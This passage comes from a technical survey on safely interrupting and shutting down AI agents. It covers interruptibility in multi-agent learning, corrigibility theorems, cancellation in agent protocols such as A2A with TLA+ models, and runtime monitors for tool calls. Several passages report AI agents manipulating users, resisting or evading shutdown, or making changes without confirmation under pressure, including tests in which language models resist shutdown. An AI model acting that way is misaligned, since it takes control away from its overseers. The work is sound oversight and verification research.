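With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of single learning steps. It has two conditions:

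- Exploration: θ can rise towards 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Independence: given all agents' current values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new value does not depend on θ.

Suppose two robots, A and B, carry a crate through a left or a right door. They earn 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. El Mhamdi and colleagues use the same game in their counterexample. Each robot is an independent learner that observes only its own action and reward. There is one state, γ is 0, and each new value is the average of the old value and the reward. Both robots start with values of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and choose the door with the higher value. The floor by the left door is wet, so an operator steers B to the right door for three rounds.

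| Round | A's values if nobody interrupts (left, right) | A's values if the operator steers B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.85 |

In round 1, A goes left in both cases. The same values and action lead to 0.8 in one case and 0.3 in the other, which violates independence. A then switches to the right door. B's value for right falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.6 and 0.8, which is more than its value for left. Both robots keep using the right door after the floor has dried and the operator has gone.

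Joint-action learners observe every agent's action and keep a value for each combination of actions. In round 1, A would lower its value for "A left, B right" and leave "both left" at 0.6. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and their learning rule is neutral, meaning that neither the rule nor its data depends on θ once the joint action is known. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not. However, ten robots with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, and every robot must observe all the others.

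Independent learners can meet the definition if they receive a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and discard the steps in which one was. In the example, A would discard all three rounds and keep its values of 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining steps have the same probabilities as they would without interruptions.

This repair works only if the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome of the step. If people marked a step as interrupted because it ended badly, discarding it would remove the bad outcome from the data, and the learner would learn that its action was safe. People often stop a machine because of what it has just done, so the learner has to keep the step that provoked the stop and discard only the steps in which a person was in control.

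The repair also wastes data. If 20 robots are each independently interrupted in 5% of steps, they discard about 64% of all steps. The interruption signal must also reach every robot, because a robot that misses it will learn from the interrupted step as usual.

Even joint-action learners may end up at the right door. Suppose A explores by trying the right door once while the operator is steering B there. The value of "both right" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, above the value of "both left". The update is correct, so the definition is still satisfied. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can favour one of several stable outcomes by making the agents practise some actions more than others.

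### Why one run cannot show a violation

An inspector who arrives a week later finds both robots using the right door. Their log doesn't reveal the fault, because robots that nobody had interrupted might also have settled on that door. The inspector has to compare learning with and without interruptions. Dynamic safe interruptibility is therefore a hyperproperty, like Halpern's requirement on a database's knowledge.

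Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term. Let T be the set of all traces that a system can produce. An ordinary property P is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of traces:

- the system satisfies P if T ⊆ P
- the system satisfies **H** if T ∈ **H**

One of their main examples is noninterference, the computer security requirement that commands from users with a high security clearance must not affect what users with a low clearance observe. To test this, one checks whether, for any trace, the system could also produce a trace with the same public events and no secret commands. El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition compares only the probabilities of the next update. Requiring the learned values to stay the same when interruptions are deleted would be closer to noninterference, but it would be too strict, since interruptions also change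 which experiences an agent has.

Some hyperproperties are almost as easy to check as ordinary safety properties. A k-safety property is one whose every violation shows in at most k finite traces taken together. For a learning rule without randomness, a useful one with k = 2 is:

`for all traces t and t′: always (same values and same experience → next same values)`

An engineer can check the formula by running two copies of the program and looking for a reachable state in which they disagree, a technique called self-composition. The check would catch a rule that treats interrupted steps differently, but not the independent learners in the example. A's rewards in round 1 differ, so its experiences differ too, and the formula holds. The interruption changed the probability of each reward, which the formula does not cover.

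*A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) presented HyperLTL, a temporal logic for such formulas, with a model checker for part of it. HyperLTL compares traces step by step. If one robot pauses for five steps, its tenth step corresponds to the fifth step of an uninterrupted robot, so comparing their tenth steps is meaningless. *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez) extends the logic to traces that do not advance together, as is normal in distributed systems.

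Refinement, which Yaman and colleagues used to check their care robot, does not always preserve hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a program that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of it and reveals the secret. Refinement does preserve safety hyperproperties, including the formula above.

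To compare probabilities, an engineer can model the learners as a Markov decision process, which combines chance with free choices such as when the operator interrupts. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) note in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* that no algorithm can check every probabilistic hyperproperty of such models. For a smaller class that compares the probabilities of events, they give algorithms that often run in polynomial time. For example, an engineer can check whether A is as likely, to within 0.01, to come to prefer the right door from a starting state with interruptions as from one without. The model has to be finite, so the engineer must round the learned values. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) takes a statistical approach to larger models.

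### Defining obedience to a shutdown request

In these definitions, a person's command overrides the agent's action. A more capable agent might be able to ignore the command or influence whether anyone gives it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this with a chatbot that earns reward for keeping its user talking. The chatbot first decides how to shape the conversation. The user then does or does not request shutdown, and the chatbot decides whether to comply. It might, for instance, open a new chat window instead. Its policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

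- Obedience: if the user requests shutdown, the chatbot and any agents it has created shut down.
- Vigilance: the user requests shutdown whenever letting the chatbot continue has a lower expected value for the user than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the chatbot down would not leave the user worse off than a neutral baseline, on average.

Obedience requires `P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1`. The "do" operator imposes the request whether or not the user would have made it. An agent that would refuse a request therefore violates obedience even if it talks its user out of making one. Hiding the stop control violates vigilance, because the user cannot request shutdown when it matters. Caution excludes an agent that makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would do too much harm.

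Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never has negative expected value for the user. They also show why shutting down whenever the user would benefit is not enough. Their chatbot could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction, infer what the user really wants, and do the opposite of what it was told. It would shut down at the right times, but a user who simply wanted to be obeyed would have no control over it.

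The hard part is training an agent to meet these conditions. One older method, utility indifference, gives the agent a reward to compensate for being shut down, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request. Such an agent may still create other agents that do not stop. Carey and Everitt's algorithm imposes the three conditions directly. It requires knowledge of what the user values, and they concede that with this knowledge one could build an agent that needs hardly any instruction.

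Nayebi (2025) tries to avoid this problem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A "corrigible" agent accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart to preserve the order. For example, the weights might be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with the task worth between −1 and 1. Acting without approval would then lose the agent 20 points on the top objective and gain it at most 19 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together, so it waits.

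The agent waits before every action, so a fleet of such agents could overwhelm the people who answer, as Waymo's cars did. The theorem for a single decision is otherwise convincing within its model. Another theorem covers many decisions and small errors in the learned objectives, but its assumptions are very restrictive. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight first multiplied by the task's maximum value. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth-largest weight, and therefore smaller than M/4. As printed, the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so a reward one step away counts less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. Developers usually train agents with γ close to 1. The bound on failures also grows quickly. With γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply the error by 11,111.

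### Undecidable in general, checkable within limits

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing but run P, then disables its off switch if P finishes. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that could judge every agent would also solve the halting problem. According to Nayebi, the question stays undecidable even for a verifier with access to the results of current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

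The result applies to a method that must handle all agents for unlimited time. It does not rule out a proof about one particular agent, and it does not apply to models with finitely many states, for which a model checker can decide whether a property always holds. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to a decidable class of agents, but Krook and colleagues did so when they designed their car's supervisor.

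Nayebi's alternative is to consider only a fixed number of steps. He argues that a randomised algorithm can then efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of a violation. This seems too strong as stated. An agent could draw a random 64-bit number and misbehave for exactly one value, and a million test runs would almost certainly not reveal it. An efficient test for all such agents would also solve the satisfiability problem of logic, for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists. The result presumably requires any possible violation to have at least some minimum probability. Tests can support a weaker claim. After 3,000 independent runs without a violation, one can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below about 0.1% per run.

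### From the theorems to trained models

The proofs about safe interruptibility assume that the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. A neural network has no separate entries, so learning from one situation changes its behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into, but they leave this case to future work.

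Developers also often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. A language model may also have learned about shutdown from its training text, and removing the effect of past interruptions would not remove what it learned there.

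Recent theory mostly concerns agents that understand what a stop button does. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), theorems by Elliott Thornley show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions often try to prevent or cause the button press, and that patience can strengthen this incentive. The low γ in Nayebi's theorem is therefore a serious limitation, since patient agents most need a guarantee. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates, so the agent need not already pursue the user's interests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires less: an agent must shut down only in specified circumstances, and it may encourage a shutdown request when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

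*The Law of Stop* concludes that a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly calls for shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning. It defines interruptibility informally, as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. None of the formal definitions above covers reversing actions.

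For trained models, the available evidence comes from tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test. It cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, whose title states that unfinished tasks cause some leading language models to resist shutdown.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compares matched runs, with and without an interruption, of a simulated drone whose neural network keeps a memory of recent observations. After a supervisor temporarily took control, the drone collided more often than it would have without the interruption. The manoeuvres during the takeover had changed the contents of its memory. The drone had not learned to avoid supervisors, because its training had already ended. The best of three networks redesigned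 to take interruptions into account had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for language-model agents that carry out tasks on websites. Users added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through a task. Across six models, agents often kept acting on assumptions that the user had already changed.

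## Cancelling and rejecting tasks between language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step, such as calling a tool or asking another agent for help. An agent that has passed work to others cannot cancel a task just by stopping itself. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of a user who asks a financial planner to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. The host agent, which deals with the user, splits the request among a data agent that gathers market data, a planning agent that calculates the risk, and a transaction agent that makes the investment. If the user cancels while the transaction agent is sending the money, the host may report the task as cancelled even though the payment is still going through.

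Agents from different companies need a common protocol for such exchanges. Google published one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A2A treats the agent that receives a task as opaque. The client, which sends the task, receives a description of the other agent's skills, a task identifier, any messages and results, and the states the task passes through. It has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so it depends heavily on what the task states mean.

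### What the A2A task states promise

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, defines nine task states. One is a placeholder for an unknown state, and `submitted` and `working` describe active tasks. Four states are final: `completed`, `failed`, `canceled` and `rejected`. The other two, `input-required` and `auth-required`, are for interrupted tasks.

| State | What it means | What the reference leaves to the implementer |
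|---|---|---|
| `canceled` | The task ended before completion | Whether sub-agents have stopped, and what happens to effects already made |
| `rejected` | The agent has decided not to perform the task | Whether to give a reason, and what to do about work done before a late rejection |
| `input-required` | The agent needs more input from the user | How long to wait, and what to do if nobody answers |
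| `auth-required` | The agent needs authentication to proceed | The same |

Rejection is a way of declining, and the two interruptions are ways of deferring. Cancellation halts one task but not the agent, and the task does not restart. According to Ghumare, a message to a finished task produces an error, so a user who cancels a task and then wants it done after all needs a new task. Trying to cancel a finished task also produces an error, so the client learns that it cancelled too late.

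`rejected` is weaker than the definition of declining given earlier, which allowed no action after the request. An A2A agent may reject a task at the start or later, once it has determined that it can't or won't proceed. The transaction agent could buy half the shares and then reject the task. The state can therefore promise only this:

`always (rejected → always no further action)`

The interruptions have no deadline, so unlike a deferral, they don't require the agent to return to the request. The default way of sending a message has a similar gap, because the call returns only when the task reaches a final or interrupted state. A client without its own time limit could wait forever for an agent that has crashed.

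### A plan with no room for cancelling

Allegrini and colleagues wrote 30 temporal-logic properties for systems like the financial planner, 16 about the host agent and 14 about the life of a single sub-task. In the branching-time notation they use, AG means "always, on every path", AF "eventually, on every path" and AX "in the next state, on every path". They have not yet checked any system against the properties, so for now the main question is whether the formulas express what an engineer would want.

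Three of the host's properties, in simplified notation, are:

- HP4: `AG (plan → for every i in the plan: AF invoked(i))`
- HP10: `AG (invoked(i) → every predecessor of i is COMPLETED)`
- HP11: `AG (reply → for every i in the plan: i was invoked)`

HP4 requires the host to invoke every sub-task it has planned, which means handing each one to an agent or tool. HP10 requires it to wait for the results a sub-task depends on, and HP11 forbids it to reply to the user until it has invoked every sub-task.

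Suppose the user cancels while the planning agent is calculating the risk. That sub-task becomes `CANCELED`, and another property keeps it there permanently. Because it will never be `COMPLETED`, HP10 forbids the host to invoke the investment, while HP4 requires it to. The host also can't confirm the cancellation, because HP11 forbids a reply until the host has invoked the investment, even though HP1 requires a reply to every request. Dropping HP10 would remove the contradiction but make the outcome worse, since the host could then satisfy the other properties by making the investment the user had cancelled.

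Declining sometimes causes the same problem. If the data agent rejects the first sub-task and no other agent can replace it, the later sub-tasks can never start. But if the transaction agent rejects the last sub-task, HP4 and HP11 still hold, because the host did invoke it.

The host itself has almost no way to decline a request. HP2 and HP3 together require it to turn every request into a plan, and HP4 requires it to carry out that plan, even if the user has asked it to send their savings to a fraudster. The host can refuse only by producing an empty plan, which satisfies HP4 and HP11 because it contains nothing to invoke, though refusals were presumably not meant to work this way.

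The lifecycle property TL1 allows for cancellation. It requires every sub-task to end as `COMPLETED`, `ERROR` or `CANCELED`, and the user or an outside agent can cancel a sub-task "at various points". But TL2 requires a sub-task that is ready for an outside agent to eventually be on its way there, so the property fails if the user cancels the sub-task first. TL4 and TL6 have the same problem.

The lifecycle also has no state for a rejection. The host would probably record a rejection as `FAILED`, after which it may try again or choose a fallback agent. That is sensible if the first agent was too busy, but if the agent declined because the action is not permitted, the host would be looking for another agent that will do it.

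The repair is to add a final state `REJECTED` and let `closed` mean `COMPLETED`, `ERROR`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`.

| Property | As published | Amended |
|---|---|---|
| HP4 | `plan → AF invoked(i)` | `plan → AF (invoked(i) or closed(i))` |
| HP11 | `reply → i was invoked` | `reply → closed(i)` |
| TL1 | `CREATED → AF (COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED)` | `CREATED → AF closed` |
| TL2 | `READY and outside agent needed → AF DISPATCHING` | `READY and outside agent needed → AF (DISPATCHING or CANCELED)` |
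| TL4 | `DISPATCHING → AF IN PROGRESS` | `DISPATCHING → AF (IN PROGRESS, FAILED or closed)` |
| TL6 | `AWAITING DEPENDENCY and dependencies satisfied → AF READY` | `AWAITING DEPENDENCY and dependencies satisfied → AF (READY or CANCELED)` |
| New | | `REJECTED → AX REJECTED` |

Each formula stands inside AG, and those for HP4 and HP11 apply to every i in the plan. When the user cancels the risk calculation, the host can now mark the investment as `CANCELED` without invoking it, and then reply. (The amended HP4 also covers sub-tasks that the host carries out itself. The published version doesn't, because it requires a call to an outside agent or tool.)

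A host that cancels every sub-task immediately would satisfy all of this, so cancellation needs a cause:

`AG (CANCELED(i) → cancellation requested or a predecessor of i closed without completing)`

The new HP11 is also stricter than the published one, which requires only that the host has started every sub-task, so the host may reply while the transaction agent is still working.

### A cancellation race in TLA+

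A small TLA+ model shows what can go wrong. A TLA+ specification consists of a condition on the starting state, a description of the possible steps, and invariants that must hold in every reachable state (Zheng and Zhang, 2026, *AgentRFC*). The model checker TLC searches a finite version of the system for violations.

In the model below, `parent` is the state of the user's task as the host reports it, and `sub[s]` is the state of sub-agent s. A prime marks a value after a step, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Variables that a step does not mention keep their values.

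```
Init      ≜ parent = "working" ∧ ∀ s : sub[s] = "working"

Cancel    ≜ parent = "working" ∧ parent′ = "canceled"
Pay(s)    ≜ sub[s] = "working" ∧ sub′[s] = "paying"
Paid(s)   ≜ sub[s] = "paying"  ∧ sub′[s] = "completed"
Stop(s)   ≜ parent = "canceled" ∧ sub[s] = "working" ∧ sub′[s] = "canceled"

Next      ≜ Cancel ∨ ∃ s : (Pay(s) ∨ Paid(s) ∨ Stop(s))

Invariant ≜ parent = "canceled" ⇒ ∀ s : sub[s] ≠ "paying"
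```

`Stop(s)` happens when the cancellation reaches sub-agent s. TLC can put any number of other steps before it, which has the same effect as a slow network. A sub-agent that is already paying cannot stop. The invariant is that no sub-agent is making a payment once the host has reported the task as cancelled.

Two steps are enough to violate it:

| Step | Host reports | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|
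| Start | working | working |
| `Pay` | working | paying |
| `Cancel` | canceled | paying |

The same two steps in the opposite order also violate the invariant. The host reports the cancellation, and the transaction agent then starts the payment because the order to stop has not reached it. Having the host ask whether a payment is under way before it reports might prevent the first trace, but it would not prevent the second, in which no payment has begun when the host asks.

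The host has to wait until every sub-agent has acknowledged the cancellation. This requires an intermediate state, `canceling`, and an initially empty set, `acked`, of the sub-agents that have replied. `Pay` and `Paid` remain unchanged.

```
Cancel    ≜ parent = "working" ∧ parent′ = "canceling"
Stop(s)   ≜ parent = "canceling" ∧ sub[s] = "working" ∧ sub′[s] = "canceled"
Ack(s)    ≜ parent = "canceling" ∧ sub[s] ∈ {"completed", "canceled"}
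            ∧ acked′ = acked ∪ {s}
Report    ≜ parent = "canceling" ∧ acked = Subs ∧ parent′ = "canceled"
```

A sub-agent replies only after it has finished or stopped, and no step leads out of either state. So when `acked` contains all the sub-agents, none can be paying, now or later. This argument covers any number of sub-agents, but TLC would have to check each number separately. The repaired model has 11 reachable states with one sub-agent, 49 with two and about 60 million with ten.

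A2A has no `canceling` state, so the client would still see the task as `working`. The payment may also have finished before the order to stop arrived. In that case the invariant holds and the host correctly reports a cancellation, but the user's $1,000 has already been paid. An A2A status can include a message, which the host should use to list what the sub-agents completed.

### When a sub-agent never acknowledges

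If one sub-agent crashes before replying, `acked` never contains every sub-agent, `Report` never becomes possible, and the task stays in `canceling` forever. The invariant still holds, so TLC reports no error if it checks only the invariant. The property `always (canceling → eventually canceled)` fails. An engineer can make the property hold by assuming that every sub-agent eventually replies, but a sub-agent that crashes before replying violates that assumption.

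The host can't solve this by giving up after a minute and reporting `canceled`, because the silent agent may be in the middle of a payment. It can, however, report something weaker:

`always (cancellation requested → within D (canceled or unconfirmed))`

A2A has no state called "unconfirmed". The host could use `failed`, with a message that the payment may have gone through. But `failed` is final, so the host couldn't correct it if the acknowledgement arrived an hour later. While the user is available, `input-required` looks better. The host can explain that the transaction agent is not answering and ask whether to keep waiting, and the task stays open in the meantime.

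If an agent's permission expires, the host can know that the agent's task has stopped without an answer from the agent, as with a robot's lease. Suppose the bank accepts the transaction agent's orders only until 15:00 and completes each within a minute. After 15:01 the host knows that no payment is under way, although it still has to ask the bank whether one took place. The bank has to enforce the expiry, since a faulty agent might ignore it.

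Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a way to notice silent agents sooner. They note that only the client of an A2A task can see its state, so the user in this example sees the host's task but not the transaction agent's. In their draft, agents send regular heartbeats to a status server, which marks an agent as unreachable when they stop. The draft also adds task states such as `delegated` and `timed-out`. The heartbeat should come from the agent's main work loop, because a separate part of the program might keep sending signals after the agent had stopped making progress. A missing heartbeat shows only that contact has been lost, so an unreachable agent may still be paying.

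A sub-agent that has delegated to other agents must collect their acknowledgements of a cancellation before it sends its own, which is a form of the termination detection described earlier for robots. This fails if agent A delegates to B and B delegates back to A, because each would wait for the other to acknowledge first. Allegrini and colleagues list such circular delegation among the risks. Since agents are opaque to each other, A may not notice the circle. If every sub-task carried an identifier of the original request, A could recognise its own request and reject it.

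### Model checking the published protocols

Zheng and Zhang used TLC to check five agent protocols, including A2A and MCP, which connects agents to tools. They collected the sentences in each specification that set out what a program must, should or may do (37 for MCP) and converted them into TLA+. They then checked each protocol against 11 security principles, running TLC separately for each principle because it stops at the first violation. Every step in a model belongs to the protocol, its environment or an attacker, so a trace also shows whether the violation needs an attack. They found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle.

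Most of these are not breaches of a protocol's own rules. The researchers chose the principles, and they record for each one whether the protocol requires it, recommends it or doesn't mention it. One principle bears directly on halting:

`always (session closed → credentials revoked)`

An agent can keep acting after its session ends if its credentials still work. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up study using a tool called AgentThread, found some weakness on this point in all five protocols. In one model, the weakness TLC found required no attacker, because nothing revoked the credential after the session closed.

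The follow-up study reports 35 violations in single protocols. It also covers eight models in which a program called a bridge connects two protocols, or two systems that use the same one. In these combined models, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. The earlier study had five such models, in which 20 of 21 invariants failed. Broadly, information or authority crosses the bridge without the checks that applied on the other side. The failures show how little the specifications require of a bridge. They don't measure how often deployed systems fail, because the researchers wrote the requirements and modelled the bridges themselves. For cancellation, a useful requirement is that ending a task on one side of the bridge also ends the work it started on the other.

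A violation in a model may not occur in a real program. AgentThread therefore replays TLC's traces on real software libraries. A hand-written adapter translates each step into a call to the library, and the tool checks the invariant after each step. Where no suitable call exists, the researchers inspect the source code to confirm that the protection is missing. They ran 80 tests in all, which confirmed 12 of the 35 single-protocol violations. In one case, the real software's message transport layer prevented a violation that occurred in the model.

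An engineer could test the cancellation race in the same way. They would connect the transaction agent to a simulated bank, wait for a payment to begin, cancel the parent task, and check whether the host reports `canceled` while the payment is still open. If so, the implementation has the fault. Passing the test rules out only this sequence of events, and the implementation may still depart from the protocol elsewhere.

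The models in these studies are small. AgentThread's model of A2A has four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, with each run limited to 12 operations. A violation found in such a model can normally occur in larger systems too, because the additional agents can stay idle while the same steps happen. Finding no violation is evidence only for the sizes checked, as the deadlock in Fu and colleagues' car showed.

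### Protocols written by a language model

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the coordination protocol for each task and used TLC to find mistakes in the protocol. The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels for their messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a programming notation that a tool translates into TLA+. If an agent may either approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC explores both possibilities, even if a real agent would rarely choose one of them. When TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace and edits the steps.

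The 48 tasks involve three to seven agents. TLC accepted 30 of the protocols (62.5%) at the first attempt and the other 18 after at most four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In six of those, a coordinating agent finished after receiving the expected number of messages while another agent was still retrying a failed step, so the retrying agent's next message had no receiver. A similar error occurs when a host reports a cancellation too early.

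Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks 3,456 times with two smaller language models as the agents. The results for the stronger of the two, gpt-5-mini, were:

| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified steps in their instructions, and a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| The same instructions, without this monitoring | 69.7% | 21.1% |
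| A mediator that handles all coordination for them | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so more than half of its runs ended with something unfinished.

A separate comparison on 15 tasks kept the monitor the same and varied only whether the protocol had passed TLC. Deadlocks and livelocks fell from 31.1% of runs with unverified protocols to 14.1% with verified ones. TLC had ruled out every deadlock in the verified models, but the agents did not always follow the verified steps. The monitor checks which channels and locks an agent uses, but not the order. Xia and colleagues suggest that tracking each agent's position in the protocol could add this check.

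They did not check liveness, because some valid protocols can run forever, such as one in which a reviewer may reject a draft any number of times. The method could therefore miss a host that waits forever for an acknowledgement while another agent can still act, because TLC reports a deadlock only when no agent can take a step.

The small size of the models matters less here than in the studies of published protocols. Each model contains all the agents that will take part. TLC also checks the limit on waiting messages, normally three per channel, as an invariant, so a protocol that passes never needs a longer queue. A more serious problem arose when a model was too large for TLC to finish checking. In some of those cases, the repair simplified the retries, and the verified protocol no longer covered everything the task required.

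### Typed sessions

A session type specifies which messages each party to a conversation may send at each point. Normally a compiler checks programs against the session type before they run. This isn't possible for a language model, so *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces the rules while the agent runs. At each turn, the software offers the agent only the tools that are legal in the current state and blocks any other call before it takes effect.

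A programmer defines the states, the actions allowed in each, and the final states. Concordat rejects a definition if any state has no path to a final state. This is the reachable stop from the discussion of Article 14. It ensures that a session can always end, but not that it will, because a session may wait forever for a person's approval.

The check doesn't ensure that anyone can cancel, either. Sikaroudi's example is a refund agent that verifies the customer's identity, proposes a refund and asks a person to approve it. The final states are "refunded" and "denied". If the customer withdraws the request after the identity check, the only legal action is to propose the refund anyway, and the session can't end properly until a person approves or rejects it. The definition still passes all of Concordat's checks. A designer who wants cancellation has to add it as an action and decide which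 states allow it, such as every state before the money moves.

Sikaroudi tested a rule about deferring, which requires an airline's agent to describe any change to a booking and wait for the customer's explicit "yes". In 50 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, simulated customers resisted the first request for confirmation with messages such as "just do it and stop asking".

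| Language model | Agent | Task runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The zeros follow from the design, because Concordat and the evaluation use the same test for a "yes". That test looks for a keyword, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agents' violations and the lack of statistically significant differences in tasks passed are more informative. When the simulated customers cooperated, neither agent broke the rule in a full run with Haiku.

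In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and τ-bench gave eight of those tasks full marks because the bookings ended up as the customers wanted. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and a check of the outcome cannot show that the agent failed to wait for confirmation.

Concordat so far covers one agent at a time, and Sikaroudi leaves multi-agent protocols to future work. Concordat also doesn't address whether a language model correctly judges when to refuse.

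### Acknowledgements and payments

The repaired cancellation model uses one variable, `sub[s]`, for both what the transaction agent has recorded and what is happening to the money. In a real system these can differ. Suppose the agent sends the bank a payment order, the connection drops, and the agent assumes that the order failed. When the cancellation arrives, the agent records the task as cancelled and acknowledges the cancellation. The host reports `canceled`, and the bank makes the payment a few seconds later.

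To find this trace with TLC, an engineer has to give the bank its own variable and state the invariant about that:

`always (parent = canceled → no payment open at the bank)`

The repaired protocol violates this invariant. It needs another rule that allows the transaction agent to acknowledge a cancellation only after the bank has confirmed that the order is complete, void or expired. If the bank doesn't answer, the host must report the cancellation as unconfirmed.

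Cancelling a task does not bring back money that the bank has already sent. Returning the money requires a new task, such as a refund, which the recipient's agent may reject.

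## Checking a language-model agent's actions before they run

The cancellation in the last section came too late because the payment had already started. A check before each action avoids that problem. In the usual design, the language model only proposes tool calls, such as a transfer of $1,000 or the deletion of a customer's record. A separate program compares each proposal with a set of rules and permits, defers or denies it. The model has no direct access to the tools, so a call runs only if this program permits it.

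The program is a monitor that can suppress actions, as described earlier for BDI agents. It can be small and deterministic, so engineers can verify it even though nobody can verify the language model. The verification also remains valid when a vendor replaces the model.

### Deferring a tool call

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a checker for company agents. The reasoning plane decides whether an action may proceed. The other four planes, which cover the network, identities, devices and data, apply that decision through the company's existing security controls. If any plane concerned fails to confirm, the action does not proceed.

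The checker can intervene at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of the audit record. The last chance to prevent an action without having to undo anything comes just before the tool call leaves the system. Tallam defines six interventions (pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back) and treats plain permission and refusal as special cases. A deferral has three inputs:

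- σ, the agent's saved state
- φ, the condition that must come true
- d, the deadline

If φ comes true before d, the agent resumes from σ. If d passes first, the checker evaluates the call again and may choose a different intervention, often a pause or an escalation to a person.

This is close to the definition of deferring used so far, but it doesn't limit the total wait. The second evaluation may lead to a pause, and a time limit on that pause is optional. To guarantee the requester an answer, an engineer would have to add a final deadline by which the checker must permit or deny the call.

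The saved state can also go out of date. Suppose the checker defers a deletion at 10:00 until a backup has finished. At 10:20 the legal department freezes the record for a court case, and at 10:30 the backup finishes. Under Tallam's definition, the agent now resumes, because φ holds. The checker should first evaluate all the other rules again:

`always (call resumed → every rule holds now)`

Tallam built and tested the core of the decision program, which takes a few microseconds per decision. Tallam gives informal arguments for the architecture's guarantees and has not yet run a test with a live agent.

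### Conditions that cannot offset one another

For the decision itself, Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes the Right-to-Act protocol. Each kind of action a has a list of required conditions, each either true or false:

`permit(a) if and only if C₁(a) and C₂(a) and … and Cₙ(a)`

If any condition fails, the system does not act. It may defer the action, escalate it or ask for more information.

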